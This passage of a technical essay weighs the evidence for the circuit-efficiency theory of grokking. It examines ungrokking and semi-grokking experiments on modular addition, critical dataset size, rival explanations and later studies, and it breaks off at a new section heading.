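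After a network has fitted its training data, minimizing the loss still increases its logits, while weight decay shrinks its weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. For example, suppose a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 2 to raise the correct logit to 10, while a generalizing circuit needs a norm of 1. The weight decay penalty, ½λw², is then 2λ for the memorizing circuit and 0.5λ for the generalizing one. The network can therefore lower its total loss by shifting norm from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one, without changing any of its answers on the training data. Test accuracy rises once the generalizing circuit's logits outweigh the incorrect logits that the memorizing circuit produces on test inputs.

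On this account, grokking requires that both kinds of circuit exist, that the generalizing one is more efficient, and that training builds it more slowly. The theory explains the last condition least. In an April 2024 interview on Daniel Filan's research podcast AXRP, Varma credited the best available explanation to a blog post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. Each memorized answer is useful by itself, whereas a generalizing circuit has several parts that are useless without one another, so the gradient on each part stays small until the others have grown.

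Varma and colleagues checked the three conditions in a very small simulation with two circuits, each a fixed lookup table. The generalizing table gives the right answer for every pair, while the memorizing table gives right answers on the training pairs and confident wrong ones on the test pairs. Training adjusts only the strengths w_G and w_M, which multiply the logits of the generalizing and memorizing tables. Each strength is a product of two factors. One factor starts at zero, and the other starts at 0.005 for w_G and at 1 for w_M. Since the gradient on one factor is proportional to the other, the zero factor of w_G at first grows 200 times more slowly than that of w_M.

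A circuit of strength w needs a norm of P × w^(1/κ), where P is the norm it needs at strength 1 and κ describes how steeply its output rises as its weights grow. The paper sets κ = 1.2, so doubling a circuit's output takes about 1.8 times the norm. It sets P = 2 for the memorizing circuit and P = 1 for the generalizing circuit, so the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm for the same output.

The simulated network memorized first. The generalizing circuit began to strengthen noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing circuit, so the test loss and the total norm fell together. With P raised to 4 for the generalizing circuit, that circuit never grew. When both circuits started with the same factors, the training and test losses fell together.

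This shows that the three conditions are sufficient to produce the curves, which is all Varma and colleagues intended. They built in the slow learning by hand. Varma told Filan that the underlying picture, in which each circuit has its own norm and the two combine only at the logits, is "completely unrealistic". In trained networks, the two circuits share many weights.

They also followed an ordinary run on modular addition, splitting the logits into a part that the angle-addition mechanism could have produced and a remainder, which they attributed to memorization. The norm peaked by step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect. The generalizing part overtook the remainder by about step 1,500, but the test loss did not start to fall until about step 3,500. In the simulation, by contrast, test answers switch as soon as the generalizing logits are larger. Their split tends to overestimate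 the generalizing part, which may account for some of this lag.

### Why the number of examples matters

Suppose a network has been trained on D examples and one more is added. The network needs extra norm to fit the new example only if it doesn't already answer it correctly. A generalizing circuit gets new examples right, so its efficiency should not depend on D. A memorizing circuit gets nearly every new example wrong, so its efficiency should fall as D grows. Varma and colleagues expect memorizing to be more efficient when there are very few examples, perhaps fewer than five. At some larger D the two circuits are equally efficient, and this is the critical dataset size, D_crit.

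Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the generalizing circuit needs a norm of 30 to reach some logit, and that each stored example adds 1 to the square of the memorizing circuit's norm. With D examples, the memorizing circuit needs a norm of √D to reach the same logit. This is smaller than the generalizing circuit's norm below 900 examples and larger above 900.

Neither norm depends on λ. Stronger weight decay makes norm more costly for both circuits, so it should change the size of the logits and the length of training, but not which circuit is cheaper. In the simulation, this follows from a theorem. For κ below 2, the total loss is lowest when

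w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ))

where P_G and P_M are the two norms at strength 1. With their settings the ratio is 2³ = 8 for any positive λ.

For real networks, the step requires both circuits to turn extra norm into extra logit at the same rate, an assumption Varma and colleagues leave implicit. If memorizing logits grew more steeply with the norm than generalizing ones, the circuits could be equally efficient at one logit size but not at another. Since λ influences logit size, D_crit would then shift with λ.

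Ungrokking follows from the existence of D_crit. If a network that has grokked continues to train on fewer than D_crit examples, memorizing fits them with less parameter norm than generalizing does, so training should gradually move norm back to the memorizing circuit. Final test accuracy should fall sharply around D_crit as the subset shrinks, and the curves of accuracy against subset size should coincide for different values of λ. Near D_crit, the theory allows but does not require a mixture of both circuits, which would give middling test accuracy.

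### Earlier versions of the idea

Shah had already sketched an explanation of grokking itself in 2021, two years before the September 2023 paper. He held that a memorizing network gives less confident answers than a generalizing one, that no useful circuits lie in between, and that the network reaches the generalizing circuit by a random walk. In his exchange with Pope in February 2022, he added that memorizing takes many parameters and that each stored answer gets support from only one training example. After the 2023 paper appeared, Shah wrote that he still thought he was right about confidence and the lack of intermediate circuits, but that Pope was right that the generalizing circuit grows gradually.

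Nanda and colleagues argued in an appendix, published in January 2023, that networks generalize because the generalizing solution is simpler. Shah has described the paper by Varma and colleagues as basically a worked-out and tested version of that theory. In March 2023, *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* gave nearly the same three conditions, except that the generalizing patterns are "favoured by inductive biases", meaning whatever leads training to one solution rather than another.

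Varma and colleagues replaced this general term with a measurable quantity, the size of the logits produced for a given parameter norm, and argued that the advantage depends on the number of training examples. Their account of why a critical training-set size exists explained a known result, so only their claims about efficiency and the effect of removing data could count as predictions.

### Measuring efficiency

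To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They got memorizing networks by training on random labels, which follow no rule. To get generalizing networks, they trained on large parts of the addition table and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the angle-addition mechanism. All were one-layer transformers like those of Nanda and colleagues. They varied λ, the random starting weights and the number of examples, and recorded each network's norm and its logit for the right answer.

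Memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm to reach a given logit as the number of examples grew, while generalizing networks needed the same norm throughout. Both results agree with the theory, but its predictions were unlikely to fail here. Most researchers would expect a network to need larger weights to store more random labels, and a circuit that computes the right answer by a rule doesn't need to change as examples are added. Contrary results would have been a serious problem for the theory, but these results leave open whether efficiency drives grokking.

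The measurements also exposed weaknesses in the theory. Networks with different random starting weights differed widely in efficiency, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that generalizing networks vary partly because they use different sets of frequencies in the angle-addition mechanism. Shah wrote that they had expected norm and logit to follow the simulation's power law, but that nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it, though they might have measured the wrong thing.

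They could have attempted a much sharper test with these data. The dataset size at which the two kinds of network need equal norm to produce equal logits gives an estimate of D_crit without removing any data from a grokked network. The paper contains no such forecast. According to Shah, the quantitative predictions they did try "fell pretty flat".

### Taking the examples away

The ungrokking experiment trained a network on the whole table of 12,769 pairs, then continued training on a small random subset and measured accuracy on the remaining pairs. Because the network had already trained on these test pairs, it never had to generalize to them in the strict sense, and the fall in accuracy is partly a loss of things it had practised. However, networks trained on large parts of the table do seem to rely on the angle-addition mechanism rather than a stored list, so losing accuracy still means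 losing the rule.

In one set of runs, they used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, or 3% to 12% of the table. Each size was about 25% larger than the one before, and they ran ten random starts per size. Test accuracy collapsed on the smallest subsets. At around 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks ended at about 70%, and on larger subsets the networks kept the rule. When they varied λ as well, the curves of final accuracy against subset size were almost identical.

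Varma and colleagues present the fall in accuracy as a sharp transition, and it looks sharp on their main graph. In an appendix, they say that final accuracy after ungrokking varies smoothly with subset size. Both descriptions can be right, because a fall within a factor of two in subset size can look abrupt or gradual depending on the range of the axis. The theory doesn't predict the width of the transition, so the claim that it is sharp is hard to test.

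Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from Power and colleagues, some using modular arithmetic and others rearrangements of objects, with 100,000 further steps of training. On many of them, accuracy fell below 100%, often to nearly zero, and on most the point at which it fell did not depend on λ. They do not analyse the exceptions. Under the theory, some tasks could behave differently because on a small enough table even the full set of examples may be below D_crit, but nobody calculated in advance which tasks those would be.

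They have doubts about D_crit themselves because the amount of data needed for a given test accuracy depended on the starting weights. A network that had already learned the rule kept a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach it. The starting point would not matter if the final state depended only on the relative efficiency of the circuits. Networks that started from the rule also always ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, even on small subsets, so the random starts had not reached the best available solution. The researchers conclude that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

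D_crit is therefore lower than the threshold that earlier researchers had seen. Networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from random weights on 20% of the same table, about 2,550 pairs, had not generalized after 40,000 epochs, while a network that has already learned the rule can keep it with less than half as many pairs. Between these sizes, the generalizing circuit is apparently more efficient, but training takes very long to find it. The theory doesn't explain why the time to generalize grows so steeply as the data shrink, and Varma and colleagues list this as an open puzzle.

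### Ungrokking and catastrophic forgetting

Researchers have known since at least 1989 that a neural network trained on something new can lose what it learned before, which they call catastrophic forgetting. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) show this with a network that had grokked an arithmetic task modulo 113. When they continued training it modulo 107, it learned the new task quickly and immediately lost most of its ability on the old one.

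Reviewers repeatedly asked Varma and colleagues how ungrokking differed from catastrophic forgetting. The researchers treat it as a special case for which their theory makes more specific predictions. Catastrophic forgetting usually happens because new examples displace old knowledge, whereas in ungrokking the experimenter only removes examples, and the network already answers all the remaining ones correctly. The network should also lose its ability to generalize only below a certain subset size, and its final accuracy should not depend on λ.

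Removing examples leaves the training loss with almost nothing to correct. A researcher who attributed forgetting to interference from new data would have expected little to happen. One who considered weight decay might have expected a decline, since it shrinks all weights and the loss restores only what the remaining examples require. That reasoning doesn't involve circuits, but it suggests that more weight decay would cause more forgetting, or cause it at larger subset sizes, and the overlapping curves contradict that.

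Varma told Filan that he recalled networks taking longer to ungrok when weight decay was weaker, a result the paper does not include. This fits the theory, in which the strength of weight decay affects the speed of the change but not its end point. Filan also asked whether the theory could account for a common remedy for forgetting, in which weights that mattered for the old task are updated more slowly. Varma thought the theory could not do so directly, because the remedy assumes that different circuits use different weights.

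### What other theories implied

In an online discussion of the paper, Shah reviewed the rival explanations of the time. He thought that only the simplicity explanation, which his own paper develops, implied anything about efficiency. The table gives his reading of what they implied about ungrokking, with an assessment of each.

| Explanation of grokking | What it implies about retraining on fewer examples, in Shah's reading | Assessment |
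|---|---|---|
| Structured representations (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues) | The network keeps generalizing, because it already has the right representation | Fair for the loss alone; the theory has nothing on whether weight decay would then erode the representation |
| Too large a starting norm (*Omnigrok*) | Nothing | Fair, although the MNIST map also has a smallest training set below which no norm generalizes |
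| Sudden instabilities in the optimizer | Nothing | Fair |
| Random wandering among solutions | Either the network stays, or it also wanders away on unchanged data | Fair; in long runs on unchanged data, they saw no such loss |

A reader had pointed out to Shah that only relative likelihoods should change anyone's mind. Shah replied that researchers work with partial theories, which make predictions about some questions but not others. This is a reasonable defence, but it puts most of the rival theories in the third row of the likelihood table. Only the theory of structured representations, if it is complete as stated, made ungrokking improbable.

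Prieto and colleagues later argued for a rival account, in which weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from merely scaling up its logits. If that were all weight decay did, it would remove an obstacle to generalization without favoring some circuits over others, and a network that had generalized would have no obvious reason to return to memorizing. Ungrokking is therefore evidence that weight decay also favors some circuits over others, at least in these networks.

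Theories in which training ends near the solution with the smallest norm are closer competitors. Lyu and colleagues proved a result of this type in November 2023. In a 2025 analysis by Boursier and others, as described by Gning and Dohmatob, a network trained with very weak weight decay first approaches the set of weights where the gradient of the training loss is zero. It then moves along that set toward smaller norms, over a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay strength.

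These theories come close to entailing ungrokking. Let N(D) be the smallest norm at which a network can answer D training examples with a margin of at least 1, where the margin is the gap between the right logit and the highest wrong one. Each added example is another condition to satisfy, so N(D) never falls as examples are added. A network that follows the general rule with a margin of 1 on every pair satisfies the conditions for any set of examples, so N(D) never exceeds that network's norm, G. With few examples, N(D) can be well below G, and the smallest-norm solution then need not follow the rule.

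A network that has grokked already fits any subset of its training data, so when an experimenter shrinks the training set, the network can drift along the set of weights that fit the remaining data. It should drift toward the memorizing solution, which has a smaller norm, and λ should set only the speed. As long as λ is small, this is the same prediction with the same overlapping curves. The argument is not quite a proof, because the drift could stop at a local minimum where the network still follows the rule, and the theorem of Lyu and colleagues covers training from large random weights, not from a network that has grokked.

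The two accounts are therefore similar, since a circuit that produces larger logits for the same norm also has a larger margin. This similarity makes ungrokking less surprising in retrospect. Work published in 2019 had already shown that gradient descent tends toward large margins in networks of this kind. A theorist could have combined that result with the argument about N(D) to predict ungrokking before grokking was known, though apparently nobody did.

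### Later work on critical size

Many other groups have used the idea of a critical dataset size, usually with a different meaning. *When Data Falls Short* cites Varma and colleagues, among others, for a threshold of around 25% of the table, and describes generalization below it as impossible. Singh and colleagues then show that a student network can generalize below it through distillation, in which the student also learns from the output probabilities of a teacher network that has already grokked. On 20% of the table modulo 107, about 2,290 pairs, students with a teacher generalized quickly, even without weight decay and with a rising norm, while students without one had not generalized after 30,000 iterations.

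This does not contradict the theory. Their 25% is the smallest share of the table from which a network generalizes within their training budget. Varma and colleagues place D_crit far lower, below 12%, so the students trained on 20% were probably above it and slow to generalize. A teacher's probabilities are also probably harder to memorize than single right answers, so the critical size might be different for distillation. The experiment shows that distillation can speed up the search for a generalizing circuit, but not that it produces generalization where the theory predicts memorization.

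*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 parameters, similarly presents circuit efficiency as the mechanistic counterpart of a threshold in coverage, the share of possible inputs used for training. The same caution applies to any threshold that researchers measure by training from random weights.

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) defines the critical size as the smallest training set from which a model reaches about 100% training accuracy and a chosen level of test accuracy. The researchers trained one-layer transformers to classify film reviews, with enlarged starting weights and weak weight decay. Test accuracy jumped from chance to about 87% after about 350,000 steps. It rose gradually with the number of reviews, from about 67% below the critical size to about 80% above it. On restaurant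 and business reviews from Yelp, cutting the data to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5%.

Varma and colleagues had given a reason to expect such gradual changes. They wrote that the sharp transition in modular arithmetic depends on there being no circuits between the memorizing and generalizing families, whereas realistic tasks involve many circuits of varying efficiency. But Zhu and colleagues did not retrain a model on less data after it had generalized, so they tested neither ungrokking nor the independence from λ.

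The closest result to ungrokking in a language model comes from *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, June 2026). They trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it had learned the rule that "Sue cried because" should continue with "she". On sentences of this kind, the model was right 94% of the time by step 925 and almost never by step 3,500, although no training data had been removed. The same kind of model trained on simple stories, where such examples are common, kept the rule in all nine runs. The frequency of supporting examples determined whether the rule survived, while the amount of data per parameter affected only how far accuracy fell when it did not.

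The name partly fits because a general rule loses to a simpler competitor. But that competitor, a habit of writing "he", is itself a general pattern, not a list of stored examples. The loss depends on the frequency of one kind of example rather than the size of the training set, and Li and Sreedhar do not explain it by efficiency. The phenomenon is related to ungrokking but does not test D_crit.

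They also found that the loss of the rule was hard to reverse. Replacing supporting examples with contradictory ones destroyed the rule, but adding supporting examples to the web text did not restore it, even at three times their frequency in the stories. In the theory of Varma and colleagues, the training data determine which circuit a network should end up using, so restoring the data should eventually make an ungrokked network grok again. The paper does not report this experiment, though it would be easy to run.

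### Ungrokking without weight decay

The theory depends on weight decay, but networks can grok without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this as their biggest limitation. They speculate that something else, such as a tendency of gradient descent, also strengthens the generalizing circuit and adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still happens. Because this explanation was added to fit a known counterexample, it needs its own test.

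Filan suggested in the interview that an experimenter could take a network that has grokked without weight decay, continue training it on subsets of different sizes, and look for a critical size below which it loses the rule. Varma agreed that the theory predicts such a loss, but cautioned that dataset size might not be the right quantity to vary if something other than the norm determines efficiency. Nobody had run this experiment at the time, and there seems to be no published test since.

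Ungrokking without weight decay has become easier to test, because the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained with a modified loss grok modular addition without any regularization. Such a network has a gradient close to zero if it already fits the smaller subset, so under most accounts it should keep the rule for a very long time. If it returned to memorizing at a definite subset size, this would be strong evidence that training without weight decay also selects efficient circuits. Prakash and Martin observed a collapse without weight decay, but they kept the data unchanged, so their result does not show whether removing examples causes ungrokking.

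### How much the prediction of ungrokking counts

The theory and the experiment appeared in the same paper, so there is no independent record of which came first. Li and Sreedhar, by contrast, recorded their predictions in version control before they read the data. Still, retraining a grokked network on a small fraction of its data is an odd experiment to run without a reason, and the theory provides one. Varma and colleagues also state that the theory permits semi-grokking but does not imply it, which suggests some care about what they had predicted. Their explanation of grokking came partly from observation, since they write that watching the two parts of the logits during training helped them form it.

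Power and colleagues had not continued training any grokked network on fewer examples. Filan knew of nobody who had discussed or predicted what would happen, and Varma agreed. The result was therefore previously unknown as well as use-novel, although researchers had long studied forgetting in general.

The theory implies a loss of generalization if the full table is larger than D_crit, the subset is smaller than D_crit, and training continues for long enough. Independence from λ also requires assuming that both circuits convert norm into logits at the same rate. The prediction specified the direction of the change and the overlap of the curves, but not the dataset size at which generalization would fall. The researchers would have called that size D_crit wherever the fall occurred. In the interview, Varma at first said they could predict the exact dataset size, but when Filan questioned this,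 he agreed that the theory does not give it.

The overlap of the curves is the riskiest part of the prediction. To illustrate with invented numbers, a well-informed reader in August 2023 might have given a 40% chance to a large loss of accuracy on small subsets and, if there was a loss, a 25% chance to its occurring at the same size for every λ. The chance of both would then be 10%. If the theory is right, the loss might be 90% likely and the overlap 80% likely given the loss, so the chance of both would be 72%. The likelihood ratio is then about 7, compared with about 2 for the loss of accuracy alone. The overlap would be weaker evidence if Varma and colleagues had tried only a narrow range of λ.

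No other group seems to have published a replication of the retraining experiment. The nine additional tasks make it less likely that the result is specific to modular addition, but they come from the same group, and all of them are small tables of equations. The likelihood ratio between the theory that predicted ungrokking and the smallest-norm theories is close to 1, because they predict the same curves.

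## Semi-grokking, a delayed rise to partial test accuracy

Ungrokking happens when the training set shrinks below D_crit. Varma and colleagues also considered a network trained from scratch on roughly D_crit examples, where the memorizing and generalizing circuits need about the same norm to produce the same logits. Such a network might memorize its data and, after a long delay, rise to only partial test accuracy. They called this semi-grokking, searched for it in addition modulo 113 and found it in a few runs. They count it among their four confirmed predictions, although they write that their theory does not strictly imply it.

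### One circuit or a mixture

In their simulation, both circuits give the same logits on the training pairs, so the training loss depends only on the sum of the two strengths. Weight decay alone determines how the network divides that sum. A circuit of strength w needs a norm of P × w^(1/κ), so its weight decay penalty grows as w^(2/κ). Varma and colleagues took this formula for the norm from simple ReLU networks, where multiplying every weight in a κ-layer network by c multiplies the output by c^κ.

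Suppose both circuits have P = 1 and their strengths must add up to 10. The table gives the penalty, without the common factor ½λ, for two ways of dividing the 10.

| κ | Penalty grows as | One circuit has all 10 | Each circuit has 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w² | 100 | 25 + 25 = 50 |
| 2 | w | 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| 4 | √w | 3.2 | 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.5 |

With κ = 1, doubling a circuit's strength quadruples its penalty, so splitting the strength between circuits gives a lower total penalty. With κ = 4, doubling the strength raises the penalty by only 41%, which favors putting all of it in one circuit. Filan compared this to investing with diminishing or increasing returns.

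In practice the two circuits never need exactly the same norm. If the memorizing circuit needs 10% more, the best division of a total strength of 10 at κ = 1 is about 5.5 for the generalizing circuit and 4.5 for the memorizing one. At κ = 4, the best division gives the memorizing circuit nothing, but training may not find that solution. For example, suppose the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm and already has a strength of 10. Until the generalizing circuit passes a strength of about 0.6, strengthening it adds more to the weight decay penalty than strengthening the memorizing circuit by the same amount, so weight decay works against it.

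Below κ = 2, a network near D_crit should end up with a mixture. Above κ = 2, it should either grok fully or not at all, perhaps depending on its random starting weights. Varma and colleagues describe both outcomes and write that their theory does not determine which one occurs.

A mixture of circuits does not by itself produce partial test accuracy. In the simulation, all test pairs get the same logits, so test accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% when the generalizing circuit becomes stronger. Varma told Filan that real networks pass through intermediate accuracies because the generalizing circuit is more confident on some pairs than on others, and he called this a place where the theory breaks down. Semi-grokking therefore requires a κ below 2 and enough variation between test pairs, neither of which follows from the theory.

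### What κ would be in a real network

The rule that Varma and colleagues used to motivate κ suggests that their one-layer transformer should not semi-grok. The two input numbers can influence the answer only through the attention layer, so their signal passes through at least four weight matrices: the embedding, two inside the attention layer, and the one that produces the logits. If the attention pattern stays fixed, doubling all the weights multiplies this signal by at least 2⁴ = 16. This corresponds to κ of at least 4, where one circuit takes over completely, whereas the simulation used κ = 1.2.

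Varma mentioned another complication in the interview. A network with spare capacity can raise a circuit's logits with less added weight norm by building a second copy of the circuit than by scaling up all its weights. Two copies give twice the logits for twice the squared norm, which is the κ = 2 row of the table. If the network can always do this, the penalty never has to grow faster than the strength, and a mixture is never better than the more efficient circuit alone. Mixtures would then need another cause, such as limited capacity or training pairs on which the generalizing circuit is weak. The theorem rules out the second cause by assuming that both circuits give identical logits on all training pairs.

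The data did not settle the value of κ either because, as Shah acknowledged, nearly all of it seemed to contradict the simulation's power law. For example, across all the networks that contained only the generalizing circuit, those with a larger norm did not have larger logits. Logits increased with norm, as expected, only among runs that shared the same random start and dataset size and differed in weight decay. Shah also cautioned that the memorizing networks had learned random labels and may differ from the memorizing circuit in a network that groks.

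Without a power law, there is no κ to compare with 2, but a weaker form of the reasoning behind the table still applies. A mixture has a smaller squared norm if each additional unit of logit requires more squared norm than the one before. Nobody measured whether it does, so in 2023 the theory gave no reason to expect semi-grokking rather than its absence. Concluding from the observed semi-grokking that κ must be below 2 would fit the theory to the result after the fact.

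The best evidence for mixtures comes from the ungrokking runs. In networks retrained on 390 to 1,494 pairs, Varma and colleagues compared the right answer's logits from the generalizing and memorizing circuits. The ratio of the generalizing logit to the memorizing one rose steadily with the number of pairs, over six orders of magnitude. If the networks always relied on only one circuit, the ratio should have jumped instead. However, their method for separating the two circuits works poorly when both are strong. In semi-grokked networks, it gave large negative memorizing logits for the right answers to training pairs, which makes no sense for a circuit that has memorized those answers. They therefore could not use it to confirm that these networks contained the mixture their theory describes.

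### Two hundred runs

Varma and colleagues expected semi-grokking to be hard to find, because training near D_crit is very slow and every random start has its own D_crit. The balance between the circuits is also sensitive to the amount of training data. If the ratio in the ungrokking runs rose at an even pace, it grew about tenfold with each 25% increase in subset size.

They therefore ran a large search over dataset sizes slightly above their best estimate of D_crit, hoping that some runs would by chance have an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit or an unusually efficient memorizing one. They used 20 dataset sizes, evenly spaced from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs (12% to 16% of the table), with 10 random starts each. They trained for tens of millions of epochs, whereas Nanda and colleagues had stopped at 40,000.

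Of the 200 runs, at least 6 clearly semi-grokked. In the main example, test accuracy spiked several times before settling at 83%, and the training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. The paper explains neither effect. It also does not state which range of final accuracies counts as clear semi-grokking, so another researcher might count more or fewer runs.

At a rate of 3%, ten runs would show no semi-grokking about three times in four, so a large search was reasonable. The researchers deserve credit for reporting its size. But running 200 trials also made it more likely that some would reach partial test accuracy for other reasons. They searched only on modular addition because of the compute required. They were able to test ungrokking on nine other tasks, since a network that has already grokked approaches the final state much faster, and they argue that those runs offer some indirect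 support.

### Plateaus that did not last

Many of the 200 runs stayed at a middling test accuracy for millions of epochs, or went through several plateaus, and then generalized fully. Varma and colleagues call this transient semi-grokking. They examined one such run on 1,532 pairs and describe it as cherry-picked. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The weight norm then dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%. At around 32 million epochs the test loss rose again, and they do not know why.

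They suspect that there are several generalizing circuits and that the more efficient ones take longer to learn. On this account, each plateau ends when training strengthens a more efficient circuit, which fits well with the sudden drop in the norm. The theory assumes that no circuits lie between the memorizing and generalizing families, but accuracy could still rise in steps because all the successive circuits would belong to the generalizing family.

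They also guess that with longer training many of the semi-grokked runs would have grokked fully, and many of the runs that never generalized would have done so partially. If they are right, the finding is considerably weaker, because a network that reaches 83% test accuracy on its way to 100% is a slow case of grokking. The theory concerns the final state of training, where equally efficient circuits would share the norm permanently.

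The ungrokking experiments support the same conclusion. Networks that started with the rule already learned reached a lower training loss than networks trained from random weights in every comparison, down to 1,494 pairs, just below the range of the search. So a better solution probably existed for most of the semi-grokked networks too, but they had not found it. If so, partial test accuracy at around 2,000 pairs reflects the difficulty of finding the efficient circuit more than a similar efficiency between the two circuits.

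The guess about longer training is untested. Prakash and Martin observed a late collapse on modular addition, so a semi-grokked network might also get worse.

### Partial grokking before the prediction

In the original experiments, Power and colleagues described an improvement from chance to perfect accuracy. However, weaker forms of grokking were in print by October 2022, almost a year before Varma and colleagues published their theory. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues described grokking on images, film reviews and molecules as relatively weak and usually less dramatic than on arithmetic. They attributed the difference to how much each task depends on learning a good representation.

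These runs do not show that two circuits were evenly matched, because partial test accuracy is normal on digits or film reviews, where even a good solution learned from a small training set makes mistakes. Modular addition has an exact rule, and a network that has found it can get every answer right, so a long plateau at 55% or 83% is more surprising there. There seems to be no earlier report of such a plateau on modular addition.

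Earlier researchers may also have classified such runs as memorization. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu and colleagues sorted training runs into four phases: comprehension, grokking, memorization and confusion. On arithmetic, they counted a run as generalizing only if it reached 90% test accuracy, so a run that ended at 83% would have counted as memorization.

### Later reports of partial and stepwise grokking

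Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) give the closest later report in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained one-layer transformers of various widths on addition modulo 113, with 2,000 to 4,000 training pairs and 11 random starts for each combination. For a width of 64, they placed D_crit at about 3,000 pairs and reported semi-grokking between 2,000 and 3,000. At all widths, the semi-grokking range spanned about 1,000 pairs.

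Most of this evidence consists of averages. If six of the 11 runs reach 100% and the other five stay near zero, the mean is about 55%, even though no run has semi-grokked. Huang and colleagues show one run with several plateaus, at a width of 32 with 3,000 pairs, so the stepwise pattern also occurs outside the original search. But the training lengths they mention are tens of thousands of epochs, and some of their middling averages may come from runs that would have reached full accuracy with more training. They interpret the plateaus as repeated shifts between memorizing and generalizing circuits, whereas Varma and colleagues suspect a succession of generalizing circuits. Neither group traced the circuits through the plateaus in enough detail to decide between these explanations.

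Test accuracy can also rise in steps on images. Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, trained networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST with enlarged starting weights (α = 8). With 7,000 images, the test accuracy of the 8- and 12-layer networks rose together with training accuracy, levelled off and then rose again, while the 4-layer network showed no second rise. This differs from semi-grokking because only the second rise came after memorization.

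Fan and colleagues link the two steps in accuracy to the feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's outputs vary. The rank fell at first, rose during the first improvement and fell again during the second. The weight norm declined smoothly throughout, but in the transient run that Varma and colleagues examined, it dropped suddenly when the plateau ended. Similar accuracy curves can therefore accompany quite different changes inside the network. Fan and colleagues also found that the pattern depended on the weight decay, λ. With 2,000 images, the network did not generalize at λ = 0.005, grokked at λ = 0.01 and improved in two stages at λ = 0.05. According to the circuit-efficiency theory, λ should affect the speed of such changes but not where they end. These runs can't test that prediction because they lasted only 100,000 training steps.

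Singh and colleagues place semi-grokking below the critical size, while Varma and colleagues place it at the critical size. Singh and colleagues also saw a late jump when they moved a grokked network to a new modulus and trained it on only a small share of the table. Its accuracy climbed quickly to about 92%, then rose suddenly to 100% at around step 28,000. Because this network had already grokked a related task, the result shows only that the last few percent can arrive suddenly and late. In another experiment, a student network stayed below 100%, which they attribute to an imperfect teacher.

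A network can also fail to reach full accuracy without two competing circuits. In the nearly linear model of Gning and Dohmatob, the useful weight can approach its ideal value while leftover weights on the noise inputs still cause errors. When the number of training examples is close to the number of inputs, these errors can make the model reach a given test accuracy late or never.

Accuracy curves alone are therefore weak evidence for a mixture of circuits. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports "fake grokking" in transformers that combine separate facts. With some kinds of additional training data, test accuracy rises late but the generalizing circuit does not form. Varma told Filan that semi-grokking would be very hard to observe in realistic settings. It requires two distinct families of circuits with nothing in between, closely balanced efficiency, and training that finds both. *Not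 All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes attempts to observe even full grokking in realistic scenarios as unsuccessful so far.

### What would have counted as failure

The formal prediction was that a network trained near D_crit ends up with either one circuit or roughly equal parts of both. If none of the 200 runs had semi-grokked, Varma and colleagues could have concluded that networks end up with only one circuit, or that they had not trained the networks for long enough. The search was a good test of whether semi-grokking exists, but it was not a severe test of the theory, in Mayo's sense, because either result could have been consistent with the theory.

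Three results could have counted against the theory: plateaus at partial test accuracy that persist on training sets far larger than D_crit, a final accuracy that depends on λ, and a mismatch between networks that approach the same dataset size from opposite directions. Varma and colleagues tested the second for ungrokking, but in their search for semi-grokking they varied only the dataset size and the random initialization. They did find the third, and responded by calling D_crit an oversimplified concept.

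The order of events is also unclear, because the publication presents the theory and the search together. The researchers chose the dataset sizes from an existing estimate of D_crit, so some measurements came before the search. Their ungrokking runs included networks that ended at about 70% test accuracy. If they had already seen those results, they knew that partial test accuracy was possible before they looked for a delayed rise to it.

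The rival explanations of the time implied little about semi-grokking, except that random wandering among solutions gives no obvious reason for test accuracy to stay at 55% for ten million epochs. Varma and colleagues also write that the theory of Liu and colleagues, in which generalization depends on structured representations, does not explain semi-grokking. That is fair for modular addition, but in the simple model of ordinary addition, a training set that is slightly too small can determine some of the positions but not others, so the network could answer some new sums and miss the rest.

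As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that under the theory mixtures had an even chance of occurring, and that the search had an 80% chance of finding semi-grokking if they did. The result then had a 40% probability under the theory. A reader without the theory might have given it 30%, since 200 very slow runs on small training sets are likely to include a few that are stuck or unfinished. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which would raise a 20% confidence in the theory to 25%. The prediction also did not specify the accuracy, the share of runs that would show semi-grokking, or how long a plateau should last.

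No other group seems to have repeated the search at the same scale, and repeating it would not by itself make the prediction riskier. For a riskier prediction, researchers would first measure how much norm each circuit needs to produce each logit, starting from a particular set of random weights. If the norm needed per unit of logit rises with the logit, they would predict a mixture of circuits and the dataset size at which it should appear, then train from those same weights to check.

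## Forecasts computed before training for model size and learned features

Nobody seems to have run that test for semi-grokking. However, two papers from 2026 contain predictions that researchers can calculate before the training run that checks them. One is the size a network must have to grok, and the other is the set of internal features it must learn.

### Model size in place of training time

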